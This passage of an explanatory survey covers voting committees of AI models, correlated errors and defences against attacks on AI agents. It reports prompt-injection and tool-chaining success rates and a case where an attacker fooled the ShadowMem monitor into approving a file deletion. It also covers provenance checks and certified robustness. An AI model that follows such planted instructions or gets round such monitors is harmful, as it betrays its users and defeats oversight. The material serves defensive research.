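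Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three such samples did almost no better than one. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. In Li and Hai's model, a majority vote among infinitely many voters errs with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is one voter's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between voters, and Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. At ρ = 0.6, if each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority errs 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter. If each voter is right 99% of the time, the majority errs 0.13% of the time, which still gives a 74% chance of failure over 1,000 steps. That last figure relies on the normal curve being accurate far from its centre, where a test of this size has few cases.

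Requiring unanimity is a common precaution, but correlation weakens it too. If five independent voters each approve 25% of bad proposals, all five approve about one bad proposal in a thousand. At a hidden correlation of 0.6, all five approve about 5% of them.

Li and Hai also tested how much a committee gains by choosing its voting threshold from measurements. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half the items and measured the loss from mistakes on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 units. A threshold that accounted for which mistake was worse, but assumed independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50, and one that also accounted for correlation reduced it to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from deciding whether a wrong approval or a wrong rejection is worse, which a committee's designer can do without measuring any correlations.

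#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

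The vote did improve on the average model, which was right about 75% of the time. Fifteen independent voters with that accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors explain much of the shortfall. Weak models explain some of the rest, since a model that was right on 57.7% of questions had as much weight in the vote as the best one. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised way of combining the answers can recover the models' collective knowledge, but they tested only the equal-weight majority vote.

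Every model missed five questions, and all but one missed five more. Of these ten, two asked about a specific legal resolution that the prompt didn't include, one depended on a court ruling too recent for the models' training, and another was faulty. A search tool can supply a missing document, which a second model from another developer can't.

### What diversity buys

A second voter is useful if it is right where the first is wrong, even if it's less accurate overall. Suppose a committee of two acts only when both voters agree, and model A errs 1% of the time. If the second voter is another sample of A that shares half of A's errors, both are wrong on 0.5% of decisions. If the second voter is a different model that errs 3% of the time but independently of A, both are wrong on only 0.03%. However, the committee then abstains on about 4% of decisions instead of 1%, because the voters disagree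 more often.

Weaker members can outvote a stronger one, so a weaker but different model is more useful as a check that can block an action than as another equal vote.

Models from different developers can still make the same errors. In the Colombian test, the models' answers clustered by ability more than by company, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Copies of one model are still the worst case, because many copies on a committee can outvote the other members. *Hidden Clones* (2026) analyses a remedy in which each family of models first votes among its own members and then casts a single vote. If a committee has eight copies of one model and one copy each of two others, the eight copies decide every vote taken by all ten models together, but the two-stage rule gives them only one vote of three. The rule helps when families differ in size and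 none of them is usually wrong, but it makes no difference when families are the same size.

Changing the prompt is easier than changing the model, but it probably adds less variety among the voters. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes to the prompt and the sampling settings did little to make one model's code more varied.

Giving the voters different information may help most, because many shared failures come from what the voters read. In the invoice example, three copies all read the supplier's doctored line. If one voter sees only the account number and the company's past payments to that supplier, the doctored line can't reach it. The two kinds of voter then fail together only if the adversary controls both the invoice and the payment records.

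#### Looking at minority answers

Sometimes one voter has the right answer and the rest are wrong. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) merge the voters' lines of reasoning into a tree, find the points where the branches part, and ask a model which branch has the better argument there. They trained this model on examples in which the popular branch was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so popularity was not a useful cue.

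The method beat majority voting by an average of 3.2 points across four multi-agent designs and four benchmarks. On questions where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, which majority voting always gets wrong, it recovered the right answer 65% of the time in school mathematics and 82% of the time in competition mathematics. The tests used small models with three to eight billion parameters, and the method cannot recover the right answer when every voter is wrong.

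#### Measuring joint failure

The most direct way to measure shared failures is to run all the candidate voters on the same cases with known answers and count how often the majority is wrong. Suppose three models each err on 5% of 2,000 cases. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 15 cases. If it's wrong on 60, its error rate is 3%, and adding a fourth and fifth voter like these will help little. The tester can then swap in a different model and see whether the count falls.

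Detecting rare joint failures takes large tests. If one case in a thousand misleads every voter, a test of 300 random cases has a 74% chance of containing none of them. By the same rule as for single voters, showing with 95% confidence that joint failures are rarer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 random cases without one. Oversampling cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as unusual formats, missing documents, recently changed rules, and steps where one voter has already failed, is a more efficient way to find shared failures, but it can't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

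A system can also watch for signs of trouble as it runs, as MAKER did when it discarded overlong and badly formatted answers.

### Security amplification

An outside adversary can deliberately search for inputs that make all the voters fail together, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk. If one invoice in a million would mislead every voter, honest suppliers will almost never send such an invoice, but a dishonest supplier only has to find one.

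Christiano called this problem security amplification. The aim is to use many copies of a policy to build one whose bad inputs are much harder to find. A system that has bad inputs is still safe in practice if finding one is infeasible.

The difficulty of finding a bad input has to multiply with each round of amplification. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 attempts to find one for the original policy. After twenty rounds, the attacker needs about a billion attempts if each round doubles that number, but only 21,000 if each round adds another 1,000.

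Reliability amplification addresses a different source of failure, the randomness between copies given the same input. If an input makes each copy fail 20% of the time, five independent voters reduce the failure rate to 5.8%. If it makes each copy fail more than half the time, voting increases the failure rate. Security amplification therefore has to bring an attack's success rate on each copy below half before voting can reduce it further.

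Christiano's method for breaking inputs into small pieces is called meta-execution. Each copy of the policy handles one piece and passes on an abstract description, such as "a sentence made of these words", while other copies hold the words. Suppose the policy fails whenever it reads a particular phrase. No single copy reads the whole phrase, and the copies can vary their own wording at random, so an attacker would have to get the system to produce the phrase on its own. The method has to work without anyone knowing which phrase is dangerous. It also needs a fairly secure starting policy, because one that fails on many ordinary inputs is too unreliable to build on.

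Persuasive arguments are harder to break into harmless pieces. The system could check each inference separately, such as whether a conclusion follows from two premises, but a wrong argument could still look convincing at every level of detail. Repeated amplification wouldn't make such arguments any harder to find, so they would limit how secure the method could become. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example. He still found the general approach plausible even after giving up on meta-execution as a complete solution.

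Christiano suggests having voters judge random variants of the same input, with details or wording changed, so that an attack that depends on one exact formulation doesn't reach all of them. Committees can easily do this today, but an attack that still works after such changes will still reach every voter.

### Attacks spread over many steps

An adversary can also divide an attack into parts that each look harmless. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with 644 cases in 28 simulated environments, such as a bank account, an office workspace and an online shop. In two of the five kinds of attack, the adversary was the user, who led the agent towards a harmful result over several turns. In the other three, the adversary controlled some of what the agent read or remembered. Another model planned each attack and adapted it to the agent's responses.

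The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The first two columns compare a single planted instruction with one that the adversary spread over several steps. In "tool chaining", the adversary gets the agent to take a series of actions that are harmless separately and harmful together.

| Model behind the agent | Planted instruction, one step | Planted instruction, several steps | Tool chaining | Average of all five kinds |
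|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 94.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 94.6% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 95.9% | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 73.3% | 28.9% |

(Jiang and colleagues give 69.9% as GPT-5.1's average, but their five rates for it average 60.2%.) All four models are more than one generation old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The differences between the columns are more informative. GPT-5.1 resisted nearly all the one-step instructions but followed a fifth of the gradual ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both, but tool chaining worked on it in nearly three quarters of cases.

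Defences against one-step attacks helped unevenly. A classifier that looks for planted instructions cut the success rate of gradually planted ones against GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%. A safety reminder in the prompt cut the success rate of tool chaining against the same model only from 94.1% to 82.4%.

Jiang and colleagues tested single agents and didn't report whether an attack that works on one copy works on every copy, so their results don't show how a committee would do. GPT-5.1 gave in 21.5% of the time. If the same cases defeat every copy, voting changes nothing. If each copy gives in independently 21.5% of the time in every case, a majority vote of five would reduce the rate to 7%. For tool chaining, where the rate was 73.3%, independent failures would make five voters worse than one, with a rate of 88%. Anyone testing a committee can check whether copies fail together by running each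 attack ten or twenty times on fresh copies.

Voting at every step is a particularly weak defence against tool chaining because, as with steering, the harm is visible only when somebody judges the actions together.

### Misleading agents with true statements

Fact-checking doesn't stop every attack either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (November 2026), Hu, He and colleagues built social-media feeds from true statements about six news events, selecting and ordering the statements to suggest an unsupported claim. In one feed, some posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and others reported the officer's death. An agent concluded that the officer was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths.

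The study used 1,090 such claims and 14 models. For each claim and model, five separate agents read the feed, wrote an interpretation before seeing the claim, and then decided whether the feed supported it. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the claims more than 65% of the time, often with high stated confidence. These rates measure poor reasoning from evidence rather than factual error, because an unsupported claim can still be true.

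Majority voting among the five agents left acceptance of the claims between 59.6% and 75.0%, depending on the group of models. Another model, which reviewed the feed together with all five reports, accepted the claims 57.7% to 69.5% of the time. The five agents had worked separately, but they had all read the same misleading selection, and their written reasons gave the reviewing model a coherent story to agree with. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised acceptance in the two small models on which Hu and colleagues tried it.

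Their proposed remedy is a monitor with a narrower task. A model labels each post according to whether it would, if accurate, establish the claim by itself or only make the claim more plausible. Ordinary code then raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote the claim but none of them establishes it. In a smaller test, the monitor raised an alarm on 144 of 158 misleading feeds and on 7 of 158 ordinary feeds about the same events. Showing agents the monitor's assessment made their decisions more accurate by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points, depending on the model and the version of the test.

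The monitor accepts only direct support from a single post, so it also flags conclusions that follow properly from two posts together. When Hu and colleagues built feeds in the same way around claims that weren't rumours, only 38.8% of the feeds contained a post that established the claim. The monitor would therefore flag many true claims. That is tolerable if a flag leads to a search for better evidence, and less so if it simply blocks the action.

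### Defences that voting cannot replace

Voting can't correct for a misleading input that all the committee's members read, but ordinary code can limit its effects. A component outside the committee that tracks earlier steps can also help.

#### Tracking where each value came from

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent read anything but controls which sources may supply the sensitive values in its actions, such as the account that receives a payment. Someone first lists the tools that change anything and the sensitive values each one takes. When a task arrives, a model reads only the user's request and account details and sets a rule for each sensitive value. The rule may allow values from the request, from a sender whom the user named and the platform has authenticated, or from the user's protected records.

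Code labels everything the agent reads by origin, using the platform's own data and ignoring any claims in the text about where it came from. Before an action goes ahead, code checks that each guarded value appears in full in a source that the value's rule allows. This last check uses no model that an attacker could persuade.

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text that an adversary could have written never reaches a guarded position, whatever the agent does and however the adversary words the text. The proof assumes that the platform's origin labels are truthful, that the protected records start out clean, and that the list of sensitive values is complete, since the guarantee doesn't cover a value left off the list.

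The main test used 60 tasks and 560 attack cases for each of four models. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time without a defence and 0.3% with ROPE. Without attacks, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks with no defence and 36.7% with ROPE, a drop of about a fifth. Among the other defences with low attack success, DRIFT had the highest completion rate, at 18.3%.

Multi-step attacks from *AgentLAB* had success rates of 28.7% to 71.0% against undefended agents, depending on the model, but ROPE's failure rate on them was zero for all three models tested. Spreading an attack over ten steps changes what the agent reads and when, but not the source of the adversary's account number. Defences that rely on a model's judgement did worse when the attacker could keep rewording the attack. With Qwen3-235B as the agent, six rounds of rewording raised the attack success rate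 against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%.

Across all the tests with fixed attacks, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which involves no action to check. In 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient the user had properly chosen. In the other seven, the user had told the agent to take a sensitive value from a text that the adversary could edit.

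That last situation also explains most of the lost work. In one harmless task, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill according to the instructions on the bill. The account number appeared nowhere else, so ROPE refused the payment, as it would have done with a forged bill. In the purchasing example, the agent can pay a known supplier without help, but somebody has to confirm the first payment to a new one. ROPE also doesn't stop an attacker from steering the agent between two suppliers whose accounts are both on record, because both account numbers have a permitted origin.

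The model that sets the rules also matters. Attack success was 0.3% with Claude Opus 4.8 and between 1.6% and 5.8% with three cheaper models, mostly because the cheaper models loosened rules that should have stayed strict. When Ma and colleagues let the model tighten the default rules but never loosen them, attack success fell to zero for every model. With the cheaper models, though, the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, to between 15% and 18%.

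#### Remembering earlier steps

Detecting an attack built from harmless-looking actions requires judging each action in light of the earlier ones. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this with a small separate model, Qwen3-4B, in a system called ShadowMem. Before each action, the model updates short notes on the user's goal and anything suspicious so far, then uses them to decide whether to allow the action.

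For example, an adversary might have an agent find a file, look up a contact and send an email. The notes list the file as confidential and the contact as working for a possible competitor, so ShadowMem allows the first two actions and blocks the email.

Wang and colleagues tested this on tool-chaining attacks that always succeeded against an undefended agent running GPT-5.1.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
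|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge that reads the whole history | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Untrained judge with notes | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| Trained judge with notes (ShadowMem) | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

The untrained version stopped every attack by blocking everything. Training taught the model which details to keep, partly by rewarding notes that led to correct decisions several steps later. Without a defence, planted instructions spread over several steps succeeded more than 90% of the time. With ShadowMem, none succeeded against any of the three agent models, and the agents completed almost as many harmless tasks as before.

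The tool-chaining test was small. It had 18 harmless tasks, and the attack rates are all multiples of 1/24, so 8.3% probably means two attacks out of 24. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 27%. The test also left out attacks that corrupt the agent's long-term memory.

Attackers who knew how ShadowMem worked succeeded somewhat more often, in 12.5% of attacks. When a strong coding agent could also read the notes and the reasons for each refusal, and rewrite the attack in response, 25% succeeded. In one case, the attacker wanted to delete a confidential file and explained in advance everything the notes would record against the deletion, claiming that the file was an old export and that the approved copy was safe elsewhere. Nothing the agent had seen contradicted this, so the model wrote the explanation into its notes and approved the deletion.

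More voters reading the same notes would have had the same problem. The system could instead have looked for the approved copy before deleting anything, or asked one of the two colleagues who shared the file.

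## Guarantees that cover the whole sequence

Tests like those in ShadowMem cover only the attacks the testers tried. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. The limit might be the number of training records an attacker can change, or how far they can distort what an agent sees.

Most certificates for long sequences come from reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding it for what its actions achieve, such as points in a game. Some guarantee that an attack won't change the policy's action at a given step, and others that the policy's total reward over the whole trajectory will stay above some level.

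### Certifying each step or the outcome

A proof that covers every action in a trajectory also covers the outcome, but a single gap breaks this guarantee. If the proof covers 999 of 1,000 steps, an attacker can change the action at the remaining step, and the agent may then never reach the states that the proofs for later steps cover.

However, many changed actions may do no harm. In the video game Pong, it hardly matters how a player moves the paddle while the ball is flying away, so an attacker could change dozens of those moves without making the player lose a point. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to argue for certifying the total reward directly.

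Language models' replies are random, so their certificates are probabilistic. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proves that if the next reply is safe with probability at least p from every safe point in a conversation, against any permitted message from the adversary, then k replies in a row are all safe with probability at least p^k, the same bound as if errors were independent. This holds even if the adversary adapts, because p is the worst case over every safe point and every permitted message. That also makes p hard to establish, since one weak point lowers the guarantee for the whole conversation.

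Adding up the risks of each step can be too cautious when the steps tend to fail together. If two steps each fail on 5% of cases, the chance that at least one fails is 10% if the cases are different and 5% if they are the same. Certifying a figure below 10% requires an audit that runs both steps on the same cases. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) ran such an audit on agents that work in stages. With a small audit, its bound was looser than simple addition, but with a larger one it was 13.7% tighter. The guarantees also depend on the audited cases resembling the real ones. When the data came from a different source, the guarantee for one step failed on every case, although the model's first choice was still usually right.

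### Votes from separately trained policies

A committee can get adversarial voters if someone tampers with the data its members learn from. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves how much tampering a vote can withstand when the policies learn from recorded trajectories and the attacker may add, remove or rewrite trajectories.

The defence assigns each trajectory to a group, using a fixed rule that depends only on that trajectory, and trains a separate subpolicy on each group. Adding or removing one trajectory then affects at most one subpolicy. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the new one may land in a different group. The subpolicies vote at every step.

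In the proof, the attacker can choose every vote of each subpolicy it has affected. Suppose 50 subpolicies vote on a move in a game, with 30 for "forward", 15 for "stop" and 5 for "back". Each vote that the attacker moves from forward to stop narrows the gap by two. The decision tolerates seven changes, which leave forward ahead by 23 to 22, but an eighth makes it lose. In general, the number of changes a decision tolerates is half the margin, rounded down, after deducting one vote from the margin if a tie would go to the rival.

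Unlike most calculations about voting, this one doesn't assume that errors are independent or that the voters are accurate. It shows only that the tampering didn't determine the choice, so forward may still be the wrong move. The argument also applies when the operator's data may already be bad. If the operator's subpolicies vote 30 to 15 and the attacker made at most seven changes, clean data would have led to the same action.

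The same count applies to a committee of five language models. A 5–0 vote withstands two adversarial voters, a 4–1 vote withstands one, and a 3–2 vote withstands none. Discretionary choices often produce close votes, so per-step certificates tend to fail on the steps where an adversarial voter can cause drift.

#### Pooling votes over neighbouring steps

Wu and colleagues call the steps with narrow margins bottleneck states. They address these by also counting votes from the previous few steps, reasoning that the right action often stays the same for a while.

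In one example, six subpolicies choose between two actions. At the current step they split three to three, and a fixed tie-breaking rule picks the first action, so changing a single vote reverses the decision. Over the last seven steps, however, the first action has 36 votes and the second has 6. An attacker who controls a subpolicy can switch up to seven votes to the second action. The totals can then become 29 to 13 with one subpolicy controlled, 22 to 20 with two, and 15 to 27 with three. Pooling votes over the seven steps therefore raises the number of controlled subpolicies the decision can withstand from zero to two.

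Wu and colleagues also tried letting the system choose how many steps to pool by picking the window with the largest average margin. In the same example, this tolerates only one change. An attacker who controls two subpolicies can give the current step the largest margin, with a vote of five to one, so the system stops pooling and picks the second action.

They tested the method on Freeway (crossing a road through traffic), Breakout (bouncing a ball with a paddle to break bricks) and Highway (a driving simulator). The table shows results for 50 subpolicies and one of their three training methods. "Tolerance" is the average number of changes that a decision withstands.

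| Game | Score of one policy trained on all the data | Score of the vote | Score with votes pooled over four steps | Tolerance of the vote | Tolerance with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

Pooling helped a little in Freeway, where "forward" is nearly always right. In the other two games the right action changes often, so pooling made the agent slow to react. The agent's score fell by half to three quarters, and its tolerance did not improve.

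A vote of 50 subpolicies can never withstand more than 25 changes. Freeway's data contained 121,892 trajectories, so the guarantee would not cover an attacker who altered even 0.03% of them. Using more subpolicies raises the limit on changes but leaves each one with less training data.

#### Bounding the total reward

To bound the total reward, Wu and colleagues search every trajectory the attacker could cause. They start with the single trajectory that occurs without tampering. They then raise the permitted number of changes until some decision could go another way, follow both branches to the end, and record the lowest total reward on any branch. They repeat this with larger numbers of changes.

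In the vote of 30 for forward, 15 for stop and 5 for back, an attacker can make "stop" win by changing eight votes. Making "back" win takes thirteen, because the attacker has to raise it from 5 votes to 18 while cutting forward from 30 to 17. The search can ignore the "back" branch unless the attacker can change at least thirteen votes. If forward and stop lead to the same score, the guarantee on the outcome still holds even though the action can't be certified.

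The tree of possible trajectories can grow very quickly. With two possible actions at each step, ten steps give up to 1,024 trajectories and thirty give up to about a billion. Wu and colleagues ran the search on 400 steps of Freeway, 75 of Breakout and the full 30 of Highway. The guaranteed reward withstood more tampering in Freeway than in the other two. With pooled votes, finding exactly which actions an attacker can force is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The search then has to allow some actions that the attacker couldn't cause, which weakens the guarantee.

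A bigger restriction is that the search assumes an action always has the same result. That holds for some games, but not for an agent that sends emails and waits for replies. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) randomises the training instead. Its proof uses differential privacy, which limits how far a few records can shift the distribution of trained policies. If the training is differentially private and the total reward lies in a known range, tampering cannot push the expected reward below a level the operator can calculate. This bounds the average reward, whereas the search bounds the worst case.

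### Adding noise to what the agent observes

An outside adversary can also alter what the agent observes while it works, instead of altering the training data. Kumar and colleagues defend against this with policy smoothing, in which the agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before acting on it. A small alteration then makes little difference, because the noise already changes the observation by a similar amount.

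The adversary has a budget B for the whole episode. B limits the square root of the sum of its squared alterations, and the adversary can spread it over many steps or spend it all at once. If the agent reaches some outcome, such as winning, with probability at least p when nobody interferes, then it still does so under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative distribution, as before.

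| Chance of success without an attack | Guaranteed at B = σ | At B = 2σ | At B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 99% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 86% | 54% |

The formula doesn't depend on how many actions the adversary changes, and it depends on the length of the episode only through the adversary's budget. An adversary who can shift every observation by 0.1σ has a budget of σ after 100 steps and 3σ after 900.

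#### Why proofs for a single input fail

Researchers already had a proof of this kind for single inputs, such as an image that a program classifies. Noisy versions of the original image form a bell-shaped cloud, and noisy versions of the altered image form an identical cloud shifted slightly to one side. The clouds overlap so much that the program can't treat them very differently.

When an agent acts over several steps, its first action can reveal something about the noise it drew. The adversary can use this information, for example by altering the second observation only when the first action shows that the agent is already off balance. This moves only part of the cloud of noisy observations, so the result is no longer a shifted copy of the original and the proof for a single input doesn't apply.

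Kumar and colleagues solved this by extending the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933. Take all the sets of outcomes that have probability p under one distribution. The lemma identifies the set with the lowest probability under a second distribution, which here is the worst case for the agent. The proof then simplifies the adversary one stage at a time:

1. An adversary that makes random choices can do at least as well by always making the most damaging one.
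2. It can also do at least as well by using up whatever remains of its budget at the last step.
3. Fix everything that happened before the last two alterations. The noise is the same in every direction, so the worst-case damage depends only on the combined size of those two. The adversary may as well put all of it into the earlier one.
4. Repeating this moves the whole budget back, step by step, into a single alteration of the first observation.

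That leaves one shifted bell curve, which gives the formula above. In the worst case, adapting gives the adversary no advantage. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which the adversary does exactly as much damage as the formula allows, so nobody can improve the bound without assuming more about the game.

#### Results on Cartpole and Pong

The tests used 10,000 episodes for each guarantee. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and a shortened version of Pong ends after one point, typically about 100 steps. In both, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average score against any adversary was higher than an undefended agent's average score against one practical attack. That attack used its budget only at the moments that mattered most. A similar attack on the smoothed agent did much less damage than the guarantee allows, and Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell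 whether the bound was too pessimistic or the attack too weak.

The guarantee was useless for a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, because the formula has to allow for games in which one early disturbance ruins the rest. In Pong, each point starts almost afresh, so an adversary has to disturb the points one by one. The budget it needs grows with the square root of the number of points, but the noise the agent can tolerate stays the same. For an agent that handles unrelated requests, it would make more sense to certify each request separately and add up the risks.

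Showing high reliability this way takes a lot of testing. Ten thousand episodes without a failure put the failure rate below 0.03%, and the formula then guarantees a failure rate below 0.75% against an adversary with B = σ. Guaranteeing a rate below 0.1% against the same adversary would take about 140,000 episodes without a failure.

The theorem also applies better to camera and sensor data than to text. Changing one digit of an account number is a tiny edit with a large effect, and there is no obvious way to add Gaussian noise to an invoice. Christiano's suggestion of voting over reworded versions of an input relies on a similar intuition, but this proof doesn't cover it.

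#### The contrast with CROP

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify single actions as well as total rewards. At each state, the agent estimates the value of every action on many noisy copies of the observation, averages the estimates and takes the best action. Scale the values so that they lie between 0 and 1, and let v₁ and v₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions. The agent's choice then can't change while the disturbance is smaller than

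(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(v₁) − Φ⁻¹(v₂)).

For values of 0.8 and 0.5 this is 0.42σ, and for 0.6 and 0.5 it is only 0.13σ. In Pong, the limit rose and fell in a regular cycle as the ball went back and forth.

Wu and colleagues bound the total reward in two ways. One treats the whole trajectory as a single noisy input. If the adversary can alter each of H observations by up to ε, the agent's median score under attack is at least as high as a lower percentile of its scores without an attack, which is the 16th when ε√H = σ. Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2023) object in *ReCePS* that CROP handles only adversaries who don't adapt. This objection applies to the bound above, because its proof treats the alterations as fixed in advance.

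The other method searches through all the trajectories the adversary could cause, as COPA does. The objection doesn't apply to it, since the limit at each state holds for every disturbance of that size, however the adversary chose it. But it needs an environment in which actions have fixed results. In many of the tests, the guaranteed score exactly matched the score under a real attack, so the guarantee couldn't have been higher. On Pong, the search gave a guarantee above zero only for small disturbances.

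#### Later certificates

In newer work, Mu and colleagues also use smoothing, but they bound the average score directly. They model an adversary who shifts probability from good trajectories to bad ones, limit how far the distribution can move, and compute the lowest average score within that limit. The bound also covers an adversary who changes a limited number of the agent's actions. The paper reports higher guaranteed averages than earlier methods. The policy-smoothing bound is already exact for win-or-lose outcomes, so any gain against the same adversary has to come from games with graded scores.

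*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) studies how large a disturbance an agent can take before its average score falls below a required level. If the agent scores at least 100 in 99% of its noisy runs and the required average is 50, the limit is 2.3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Averages can hide rare disasters, which are the main concern with an adversarial voter. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) therefore certifies an exponential utility, which gives low scores much more weight than high ones. A policy that scores 100 in 99% of runs and 0 in the rest averages 99, but with a risk aversion of 0.1 per point, it is worth only as much as a guaranteed score of 46.

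For agents that use tools, *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) certifies a filter around the agent, not the agent itself. The filter, built from logs of past runs, limits the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm, such as deleting a database or wiring money, during a task of bounded length. The calculation assumes the worst case among all models of the environment that are consistent with the logs at a chosen confidence level.

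The guarantee holds for any agent that respects the filter, so it still applies if the operator replaces the model. It would also hold for a committee whose members are all adversarial or all misled. However, it covers only harms that somebody has defined as unsafe. An adversarial voter who sends 300 of 400 orders to one supplier causes none of those harms. Logs are also unreliable if an adversary changes how the environment responds.

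### Imitating a trusted person and asking when unsure

The guarantees for COPA and policy smoothing limit how much worse an attack can make a policy, but they don't help if the policy was bad to begin with. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) starts with an agent that knows nothing and learns to act like a trusted person, the demonstrator. The goal is to guarantee that any event the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause stays unlikely when the agent takes over.

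Imitation is hard over a long sequence because small errors lead to unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier result that an imitator with an error rate of ε on the situations the demonstrator meets can make up to T²ε errors over T steps. At ε = 0.1% and T = 100, that is up to ten errors, compared with an average of 0.1 if the error rate stayed constant. Earlier guarantees also assumed that the learner could restart after a failure, while Cohen and colleagues assume a world that never restarts.

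#### The minimum rule

The agent keeps a weighted list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so that hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight. At each step it considers only the leading hypotheses. A hypothesis is leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.

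The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator to choose. Consensus sampling uses a similar rule but compares the outputs of models instead of hypotheses about a person.

Suppose an agent is learning from an accounts clerk how to treat invoices from new suppliers. It starts with two hypotheses, each with a weight of one half. The first is that the clerk pays 80% of the invoices and phones the supplier about the other 20%. The second is that the clerk pays 30% and phones the supplier about the other 70%.

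| | Pay | Phone | Ask the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 80% | 20% | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 30% | 70% | |
| Agent | 30% | 20% | 50% |

If hypothesis 2 is true and α is 1%, the agent needs about eight answers from the clerk to rule out hypothesis 1. After that, it copies the clerk and stops asking.

The rule also works against a treacherous hypothesis. Suppose the clerk always pays suppliers at the account on record, but a rival hypothesis predicts that from 1 March the clerk will pay everything to account X. Before then, the rival makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis, so the agent never asks and learns nothing that would separate them. On 1 March, each payment has probability zero under one of the two hypotheses, so the agent asks. The clerk pays the usual account, and that one answer eliminates the treacherous hypothesis. An agent that averaged its hypotheses would have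 paid X with a probability equal to the treacherous hypothesis's weight.

Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client had four preferences of unknown strength, which gave 531,441 hypotheses about the clients' preferences. A client would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching those preferences. The agent asked for help 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

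#### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the starting weight of the true hypothesis, A the number of possible actions, and θ the probability that the agent asks for help at a given step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all future steps, without any time limit, is at most

s = A α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Because this sum is finite, requests for help become rarer, though they may never stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the sum of the cubes would be about 2.6. The agent would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 times in the first hundred million.

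The true hypothesis also has to stay among the leading ones. Unlucky answers can push it out, but the chance that this ever happens is at most α/w, which is 2% in the clerk example.

As long as the true hypothesis stays in the agent's set, the agent never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Requests for help can raise the total above the demonstrator's probability. In the table, if hypothesis 2 is true, the agent pays 30% of the time by itself and another 15% through the clerk, for a total of 45%, compared with the clerk's 30%. In general, no action becomes more than 1+θ times as likely at any step as it would be under the demonstrator. If the values of θ over a run add up to 5, no trajectory becomes more than e⁵, or about 148, times as likely, so the probability of a one-in-a-million event stays below one in 6,700.

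The theorem about events turns this into a bound that holds for a fixed number of steps t. If the demonstrator would cause an event with probability P, then the probability that the agent causes it while the true hypothesis stays in the list is at most

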